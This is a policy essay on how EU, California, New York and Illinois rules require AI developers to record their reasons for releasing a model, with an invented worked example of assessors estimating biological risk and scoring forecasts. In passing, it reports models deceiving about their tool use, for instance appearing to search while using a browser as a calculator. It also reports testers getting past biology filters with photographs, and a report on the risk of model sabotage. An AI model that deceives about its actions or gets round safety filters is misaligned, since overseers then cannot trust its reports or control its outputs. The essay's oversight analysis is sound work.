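Laws already require companies that develop the most capable AI models to write about safety. In Europe, a regulator expects them to explain their reasons for releasing a model. In California, they have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a similar law takes effect in New York on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers created these requirements mainly so that outsiders can check what companies do. Nobody seems to have tested whether the requirements also change the judgment of the people assessing a model, so any comparison with the psychological experiments is inference.

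### Reasons for releasing a model in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra obligations on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models on the market. A company can meet these obligations by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must comply another way. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

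Companies that sign have to write two main documents. The first, the Framework, contains the company's general rules. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and explains which risks it will accept and why. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must give the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

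The second document, the Model Report, covers a particular model, and the AI Office must have it by the time the model goes on the market. In a part headed "Reasons for proceeding", the company has to provide:

- a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- a description of how it made the decision, and whether outsiders such as external evaluators influenced it.

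These match the instructions to defend, falsify and explain in the murder-case experiment. Each participant followed only one of them, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one author has to do all three.

The foreseeable conditions under which a justification would fail also matter after release. Suppose a company writes that its justification depends on a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and would fail if users found a reliable way round it. If testers find one, the company must send the AI Office an updated report within a reasonable time and can't easily argue that the discovery is unimportant. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months unless, for example, the model hasn't changed.

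The Model Report must include the company's reasons and all test results relevant to understanding the risks. The company must also explain how it scored the results and supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. The AI Office can also ask for more samples.

If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report, including the test documentation, up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, and that version must contain the reasons for proceeding.

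Companies have to keep descriptions of the model, its tests and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment, in case the AI Office asks about them. The Code sets no separate period for keeping this information, and a company doesn't have to store it in one place until the Office asks for it, so the company could assemble its account of a decision long after the decision was made. Dated files would still be reliable, but anything staff added from memory would have the weaknesses of any late record.

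Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to the market, and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations.

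### Summaries in California and New York

California's SB 53 focuses on "large frontier developers". Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law in an online archive, these are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework describing how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they review their assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year.

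When a developer releases a model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. Every frontier developer has to include seven items:

- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output the model produces
- the intended uses
- any general restrictions on use.

None of these items covers how dangerous the model is. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and any other steps they took under their framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

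The law doesn't require a company to explain why those results justified the release. Readers can look up the company's thresholds in its framework, but a threshold such as "can replace a rare expert" doesn't specify which score on which test would have crossed it. The passages of the Mythos 5.2 system card that Mowshowitz quoted don't specify this either.

A company that makes an important change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days. Read literally, this rule would let a company raise a threshold on 1 June, release a model on 10 June, and explain the change on 30 June. By then its staff would be defending a decision they had already acted on, which is the situation that led to defensive bolstering in the experiments.

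California's law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law. In published documents, a company may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and it must keep the full text for five years. The five-year rule covers only the removed passages, so it doesn't require companies to keep the notes and drafts behind a decision.

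The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, repeats much of California's wording, but some differences matter for records. New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, although both states require disclosure within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation.

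The Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements. The office could probably require developers to give reasons for their release decisions without a new law.

Illinois has gone further on checking, with a law signed on 6 July 2026 that requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

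### The duties side by side

| Record | Reader | When it is due | Process or outcome | Reasons for the decision? | How long the company must keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Report | AI Office; the public may get a summary | By release, then updates | Process | Yes | 10 years for descriptions of tests |
| EU information on key decisions | AI Office, on request | No fixed date | Process | For the choice of methods | No period stated |
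| EU incident report | AI Office and, in some cases, national authorities | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's role | Outcome | Causes of the incident | 5 years |
| California framework | Public | Yearly review | Process | For changes to the framework | 5 years for removed passages |
| California transparency report | Public | By release | Process | No | 5 years for removed passages |
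| California internal-use summary | State emergency office | Usually every 3 months | Process | No | No period stated |
| California incident report | State emergency office | Within 15 days | Outcome | Why it counts as an incident | No period stated |
| New York equivalents, from 2027 | Public or state office | As in California, but 72 hours for incidents | As in California | As in California | 5 years for removed passages |

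*"Process" means that the record covers how the company assessed a model, and "outcome" that it covers what happened afterwards.*

Only the incident reports deal with outcomes, and most of them follow actual harm. They don't cover models that a company held back or risky releases that caused no harm, so they aren't enough on their own to judge how good a company's assessors are.

Incident reports are also meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies accountable. These aims conflicted among pilots, who drew fewer lessons from near misses when they answered to superiors. The European Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which seems intended to ease this conflict. But the report still goes to the body that can fine the company, so the people who write it have good reason to choose their words carefully.

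### Who decides and who can object

The large developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation, listed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it acknowledged this practice but found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

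California and New York require each company to describe its "internal governance practices" in its framework, but let the company choose those practices, including who advises and who decides. If every safety adviser opposed a release and the chief executive overruled them, the company could publish a compliant transparency report that doesn't mention the disagreement, as long as the framework gives the chief executive that power and the report isn't misleading.

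The European Commission's Code describes a sufficient way to divide responsibility for risk. A board committee oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run research or products, carries out the risk assessments and monitors how the company handles those risks. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, checks the whole system and reports to the board.

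If an assessor writes for an executive who doesn't run products, the immediate reader is less likely to want a particular verdict. From a psychologist's point of view, this is probably the arrangement's most useful feature. But the assessor still knows the launch date, and the executive may own shares in the company or need to please the chief executive.

The Code's examples of signs of a healthy company include open challenge to risk decisions, anonymous staff surveys, and no retaliation against people who take their concerns to the authorities. These are only examples, and none involves recording who disagreed with a decision. The Model Report must describe how the company decided, but a sentence such as "the committee reviewed the evidence and approved the release" might be enough to meet this requirement.

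A regulator could fix this by adding a question to the report about whether anyone who took part in the decision disagreed, and why. The majority would then have to answer the objection in a document that the regulator reads in full, which should make the objection harder to leave out. Some people will keep quiet if they expect their managers to see who objected, so the company should be able to report the argument without identifying who made it.

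### Outsiders with access

Outsiders can check a company's assessment better if they can test the model themselves. The Code requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators need those versions because a model that refuses dangerous requests may still have dangerous knowledge, and its refusals can prevent them from measuring it. A company doesn't have to provide access to a model that counts as no riskier than one already shown to be safe.

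The Code also protects the evaluators' freedom to publish. A company can't take legal or technical action against them if they follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data. The company can ask them to follow its procedure for disclosing problems, but that procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. The delay can be longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would make the risk materially worse.

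These evaluators start work after the release, so they can't improve the original decision. Other outside evaluators may test the model before release, and the company must then include any available reports from them in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality. The company must also explain why it chose these earlier evaluators or, if there were none, why that was permissible.

Both groups get access to models but not to the company's discussions. They can show that a test was too easy or that a safeguard fails, but they would need the dated notes and drafts to tell whether the justification in the Model Report contains the reasons that persuaded the company.

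The Illinois auditors might see such documents, but their task is to check whether a company complies with the law, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The developer also hires the auditor, and after a few yearly audits its staff will know what that auditor likes to see. Professionals who know what their evaluators approve of tend to copy accepted practice, so changing auditors regularly or letting the state choose them might help.

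### How the duties compare with the experiments

People in the experiments thought harder when they didn't know what their audience wanted to hear. The AI Office is fairly close to this kind of audience, because companies know the general standard from the Code but usually won't know in advance what the Office thinks of a particular model. The public, as the audience for a transparency report, fits this description less clearly, because it includes worried citizens, customers and investors who want opposite things. Companies may respond by explaining more carefully, or by writing something too bland for anyone to object to.

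However, a company rather than a person answers to these readers. A grader who scores a laboratory plan may never meet anyone from the AI Office, and may not know that the score will end up in a Model Report. A duty on the company gives that grader an even weaker signal than the written notices that had no detectable effect in the Dutch experiments. For the duty to have much effect on graders' thinking, the company would have to tell them before they start that someone will question them about their scores.

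#### Whether the reasons come first

None of these rules requires a company to write down its reasons before it decides. The reasons are due by the release, and a company that has announced a launch has usually made up its mind by then. The heading "Reasons for proceeding" also presupposes a decision to proceed. The company knows months ahead that it must record its reasons, but in the 1989 experiment early notice didn't help people who took a position before writing down their thoughts.

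Under the Code, a company must confirm its first Framework, which sets out its criteria, at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. By then the staff have probably seen most of the test results, so they could set the criteria just loose enough for the model to pass. A stricter rule would require the company to set the criteria before testing begins.

Companies can explain a decision to keep training a model or to use it internally even later. The Code allows a company to continue development only if it considers the risks acceptable, but the report explaining that judgment isn't due until the model goes on the market. In California, a company could use a model internally for about three months before sending the state a summary of the risks.

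#### Whether anyone checks the judgments later

The rules for AI developers include very little outcome accountability, the kind that worked best in the forecasting tournament. Yearly reviews, audits and fines for breaking a framework all concern what the company did, not whether it was right about the danger.

One exception in the European Framework could be valuable. Companies must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. Someone could later score these predictions against what happened.

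Suppose a company puts the chance of reaching the next tier at 30% by June and 70% by December, and it gets there in September. Its Brier scores for the two deadlines are

2 × 0.3² = 0.18 and 2 × (1 − 0.7)² = 0.18

A rival company in the same position that had forecast 5% and 10% would have scored 0.005 and 1.62. If companies often make forecasts like these, the AI Office will know that they tend to underestimate how soon dangerous abilities will arrive.

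Telling skill from luck takes roughly 80 results, on the estimate from the tournament. A company that gave two deadlines a year for each of four risks would need about ten years to produce that many. The AI Office receives every signatory's Framework, so it could pool ten such companies' forecasts and have 80 results after a year. These wouldn't be fully independent, since companies make progress at similar times. A more serious weakness is that each company decides when its own model has reached a tier, and one that made an overoptimistic forecast might be slow to admit it. Outside evaluators would have to settle the doubtful cases.

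The Code also says that companies must leave a safety margin that allows for errors in their assessments. One of the examples it gives is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a company can know only if it has compared its past assessments with what happened.

### Outside checking or paperwork

Records can be worth requiring even if they don't improve anyone's judgment. Without them, outsiders have to take the company's word for its tests, and after an accident much of the evidence may be gone. The Code's drafters argue that information about an incident is often spread across an organisation and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone notices the problem.

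A company's staff can also compare its published framework with what they see at work, and California protects employees who report certain risks. A false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to penalties, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to check claims before publication. European companies have to log how and why they changed their Framework or a Model Report, so a regulator can notice if the criteria loosen each time a model gets close to meeting them.

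The case against the rules is that they will produce mostly paperwork. Each report takes time that engineers could spend testing models, and a report on a model that has barely changed teaches people little. The Code partly allows for this by waiving the six-monthly update in such cases. A harder problem is that a regulator can easily check whether a document exists and covers the required topics, but judging its reasoning takes more work. Companies are likely to focus on whichever of these the regulator checks.

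The penalties may also make the documents vaguer. In New York, a company can be fined for breaking a promise to delay any release after a certain test score, but a promise to "carefully consider" the score is almost impossible to break. Intelligence agencies learned to write vaguely for the same reason. Europe's requirement for measurable tiers gives some protection against vagueness, but the American state laws have no equivalent.

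The outcome probably depends most on whether anyone reads the records closely. Days before enforcement began, the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The chairs who led the drafting had wanted 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. If the duties apply to between 5 and 15 companies, as the chairs assumed, 36 people amount to

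36 ÷ 15 ≈ 2 to 36 ÷ 5 ≈ 7

for each company, and every company may have several models on the market. New York is further behind. Its oversight office got its first full-time employee in September 2026, as Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reports. In November the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

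A small regulator could make better use of the records by reading a few of them thoroughly instead of skimming them all. It might pick some release decisions at random each year, ask for the dated notes behind them, and question the people who made the judgments as well as the people who wrote the report. Assessors at every company would then have some reason to expect questions in person, which they don't have when they only need to file a document.

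## A worked example: recording one release decision

In this invented example, a company wants to release a new model and needs to know whether it would give novices serious help with a dangerous biological task. The company defines serious help as novices succeeding at least twice as often with the model as with only a search engine. Nobody can test this on the real task, so five assessors (Ruth, Owen, Leila, Piotr and Jin) have to estimate the probability that the model meets the definition.

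Before testing began, the company's leaders judged that releasing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as holding back a harmless one, so they will hold the model if the probability that it is dangerous is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. They also decided then to use the average of the five estimates.

### From the briefing to the review

On 1 March, before any tests, the head of safety tells the assessors that someone from outside the company will question each of them later that month. They know the reviewer will ask whether their reasons support their estimates, but not who the reviewer is or what that person thinks of the model. In Tetlock's experiments, people thought in more complex ways when they had early notice and didn't know their audience's views. Early notice also made one kind of prediction more accurate. But most of the participants were students, and the experiments with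 imaginary bugs found no gain in accuracy. So there is fair evidence that this step makes people think harder, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate. The briefing is in person because written notices had no detectable effect on Dutch students and regulators.

Testing ends on 12 March. Three days later, before discussing the results, each assessor privately sends a probability to an administrator with no stake in the release. Owen says 4%, Jin 6%, Ruth 7%, Piotr 15% and Leila 30%. The average is 12.4%, so the company has to hold the model. The median, or middle estimate, is 7%, which would have allowed the release. If the leaders had not chosen the average in advance, someone eager to launch could have picked the median afterwards and defended it as a normal way to limit the influence of one extreme estimate.

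The estimates are private because auditors in Wilks's study who learned a partner's view early rated even individual pieces of evidence as more consistent with it. Since the participants were professionals, this is good evidence for withholding managers' opinions at this stage. Nobody seems to have tested whether collecting private estimates first protects people from being swayed by the discussion that follows.

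The assessors meet on 16 March to discuss three results. A colleague had separated these from 160 pages of background material before anyone read the file:

- With the model's help, 7 of 20 novices wrote a workable plan for a harmless stand-in task, compared with 5 of 20 using a search engine.
- Shown photographs of failed attempts, the model identified the cause in 12 of 20 cases. Its predecessor managed 1 of 20.
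- The filter for dangerous biology questions stopped 58 of 60, all of them typed.

Tetlock and Boettger showed that irrelevant facts weaken the influence of good evidence, but they didn't test sorting as a remedy, so its benefit is a plausible guess. Sorting takes little effort, and the assessors can still read the background. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) similarly puts the evaluations used to assess each level of biological danger in their own sections, apart from "additional informational assessments".

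Each assessor then writes down the strongest evidence against their own estimate and what would change it. Owen, the least worried, has to address the photographs. Leila, who has worked in a laboratory for years, has to admit that novices with the model barely beat those without it. She keeps her estimate at 30% because novices usually fail when they can't tell what went wrong, and nobody has tested whether the filter stops questions that come with a photograph. She writes that she would go below 10% if the filter did stop them.

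The company runs that test, and the filter stops only 3 of 20. Engineers spend a week extending it, and new testers then find that it stops 57 of 60. The new testers haven't read Leila's condition, which matters because engineers who know the condition might fix only what she named. On 24 March the assessors privately estimate again, giving 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 15%, an average of 7%.

The research supports this step more as a way to improve records than as a way to improve judgments. Asking people why their theory might be false reduced bias in O'Brien's experiment, but in the mock murder case the same kind of instruction changed what people wrote without detectably changing their verdicts. In the example, too, Leila's condition matters mainly because other people could act on it. If the company later changes its definition of serious help, it should list the change in its next record. Anthropic's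 *Risk Report* (2026) has a section for such changes, with an entry on its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

On 25 March the five sign the record, which includes both sets of estimates, and the administrator stores a copy that nobody can edit. The leaders will decide on 30 March. Tetlock found that asking people for reasons had no effect if they had already read the evidence. Liu found that judges gave less weight to an improper fact if they wrote their reasons before deciding, although the groups were small. Whatever the effect on the assessors, the date lets an outsider see that they gave their reasons before the leaders decided.

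Real assessments can be this quick and still change a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one by SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. SecureBio got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October 2026, reported preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It had found that an early version, with the separate biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the change added a second safeguard where one already worked.

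The last step before the decision is the review on 26 March, when the reviewer questions the assessors one at a time and grades how they reached their estimates. The grade stays the same whatever happens after the release. This step has the best support, because Baron and Hershey found that outcomes distort people's ratings of decisions, and Aiyer and colleagues replicated the finding on a larger scale. It makes the review fairer but may not improve the estimates.

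The reviewer should also keep the first version of the review. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and it recommended the original to readers. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Even in the updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. The reviewer in the example also has to judge whether the reasons are adequate, and can do so without knowing whether the conclusion is true.

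### Predictions that someone can check

Nobody may ever learn whether the 7% was a good estimate, so each assessor also makes five private predictions before the release on 6 April. This is how Ruth and Owen did:

| Prediction | Ruth | Owen | Did it happen? | Ruth's score | Owen's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outside tester gets the model above 60% on a named test of dangerous knowledge within 60 days | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.18 | 0.02 |
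| Someone publishes a reliable way past the filter within 30 days | 40% | 10% | No | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| The filter wrongly blocks over 1% of ordinary biology questions in the first month | 20% | 10% | No | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| A named public tracker puts the success rate of single attacks below 5% on day 60 | 80% | 90% | Yes | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Another company's model beats this one on the same test within 90 days | 30% | 20% | Yes | 0.98 | 1.28 |
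| **Average** | | | | **0.33** | **0.27** |

*Invented data. Lower Brier scores are better.*

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier formula shortens to 2 × (p − x)². The first event happened. Ruth had said 70%, so she scored 2 × (0.7 − 1)² = 0.18. Owen had said 90%, so he scored 2 × (0.9 − 1)² = 0.02. Ruth's five scores add up to 1.64 and Owen's to 1.36, so Owen has the better average.

The company can learn almost nothing from this result about who is the better forecaster. If someone had published a way past the filter, Ruth's score on that question would have been 0.72 and Owen's 1.62. Their averages would have been 0.41 and 0.59, reversing their order.

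Now suppose that Ruth's probabilities were exactly right, so nobody could have forecast better, and that the five events were independent. Owen would still have got the better score if the first event happened (probability 0.7), the second didn't (0.6), and no more than one of the other three turned out contrary to what both of them expected (0.864). The chance of all this is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.864 ≈ 0.36

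A perfect forecaster would lose to Owen more than a third of the time. Detecting even the gap between the large groups in the forecasting tournament takes about 80 questions, so at five questions per release, the company would need many releases to tell the two apart. Until then, it can pool all five assessors' answers and check whether the events they call 90% likely happen about nine times in ten.

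The company can get scores sooner by asking for predictions about its own tests before it runs them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), software developers similarly forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a random draw decided which way they would work.

A prediction should also name the exact test, model version and date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of SecureBio's harmless biology prompts at first and about 57% in early November 2026. An assessor who had predicted "over half" would have been wrong in October and right a few weeks later. It also helps if someone outside the company produces the figure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*,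 for example, publishes each model's results on private test questions, so developers can't train their models on them.

### Predictions that developers have published

No developer seems to have published individual assessors' probabilities for a release decision. The closest example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, from harassing users to lying about its use of tools. The researchers took real conversations with earlier models, deleted the last reply, had GPT-5.4 write a new one, and used another AI model to count the misbehaviour. They registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the real figures.

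The predictions were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, and found that it did so in 35.2. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it (p = 0.66). But it was more accurate than that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the ones a safety team most needs to foresee.

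Because OpenAI published numbers, outsiders can check them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company estimated that 99.9534% of replies would not break its policy on harassment, which leaves

(1 − 0.999534) × 100,000 ≈ 47

violations per 100,000 replies. Williams and colleagues later measured 63. Their improved simulation had predicted 37, so for harassment the improvement seems to have made the prediction worse, assuming that they counted violations in the same way each time. The paper also corrects two mistakes that the team found after seeing the results, both of which had made its own method look better.

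OpenAI could not check its next set of predictions, the estimates for GPT-5.5. It explained in the GPT-5.6 system card that it had changed its simulation too much to fairly compare those estimates with what happened. A company that wants to score its predictions has to keep the old way of measuring until the results are in, even if it has found a better one.

The method also can't help with the five assessors' main question. OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and successful attempts to get help with a biological weapon are probably much rarer than that.

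Anthropic publishes goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap and reports whether it has met them. In April 2026, for example, it reported that staff had finished an internal study of data retention on 29 March. This is a useful form of accountability, but a company largely controls whether it meets its own goals, so meeting them is weak evidence of its ability to foresee danger.

### Signs that the process has failed

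An outside reader with access to several records could look for four warning signs. All four are inferences from the research, and nobody seems to have tested whether they identify bad processes. Each can have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to ask questions.

The first is that estimates cluster around a manager's known view. If the head of research has called a model safe and all five assessors then say 2% or 3%, the evidence may be clear or the assessors may have conformed. A reader can compare the spread of estimates with the spread in decisions where no manager had given a view. If the company keeps the estimates from before and after the discussion, the reader can compare those too.

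Another reason for suspicion is a record dated after the announcement, because the people who wrote it already had a decision to defend. The length of the gap matters. Williams and colleagues describe their first predictions, from 6 March, as made before the release, but the model's system card is dated 5 March. One day after that, nobody could have known how often the model would misbehave over the following weeks. A record of reasons written weeks after a launch deserves more suspicion.

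Near-identical reasons across decisions suggest that assessors have learned what gets accepted, but similar models can also deserve similar reasons. To check, a reader could replace the model's name in a paragraph from one record with another model's name and see whether anything becomes false. If nothing does, the assessors probably weren't writing about the original model specifically.

The last sign is that no record has ever changed or delayed a decision. This takes a while to become informative. If a sound process would change one release in five, the chance of ten releases in a row without a change is

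0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so ten untouched decisions are suspicious but not damning. Corrections to earlier records count in a company's favour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic found that its first Risk Report had not considered the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models. It then raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". Critics who treat such a correction mainly as an embarrassment give companies a reason not to publish the next one.

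### What a demanding record costs

The most obvious drawback is the time it takes. If each of the five assessors in the example spends eight hours on the briefing, estimates, record, predictions and interview, and the reviewer spends 20, one decision takes 5 × 8 + 20 = 60 hours. Six releases a year would take 360 hours, about nine weeks of one person's work. That is not much for a large company, but few people can do this work, and they would otherwise be testing models. Readers have to spend time too: Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was grateful for the company's August 2026 report and thought it revealed a lot, but it gave him another 186 pages to read.

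Delay may matter more to the company. In the example, Leila's condition held up the decision for about a week, and competitors won't wait. Outside reviews can take longer if the company and its reviewers disagree. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It said that it could have resolved some disagreements with its reviewers given more time, but chose not to delay the report. That seems reasonable for a report, as long as readers can see the disagreement. Releasing a model before resolving such disagreements is harder to justify, because the company can't easily undo a release.

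The threat of a lawsuit could do the most damage to the record. If the model later helped someone cause harm, a lawyer would quote Leila's 30% first, even though the company acted on it by repairing the filter. If she expects this, she may write 9% and leave out the photographs. None of the experiments tested the threat of a lawsuit, but pilots who answered to superiors drew fewer lessons from their own near misses, and a court is more frightening than a superior. The company could let only the independent reviewer see who gave which estimate. Regulators could help by treating a recorded doubt that led to action as evidence of care.

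It may also be hard to find a reviewer with no known view. Few people understand both dangerous biology and AI models, and many of them have said in public how worried they are. A good reviewer's views also become known after a few releases. SecureBio assessed GPT-6 Astra before it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's staff could probably guess what would concern it. The company could recruit six qualified reviewers, some known to be cautious and others relaxed, and choose one at random after the assessors have signed the record. The assessors would know the range of views they might face, but they couldn't tailor the record to a particular reviewer.
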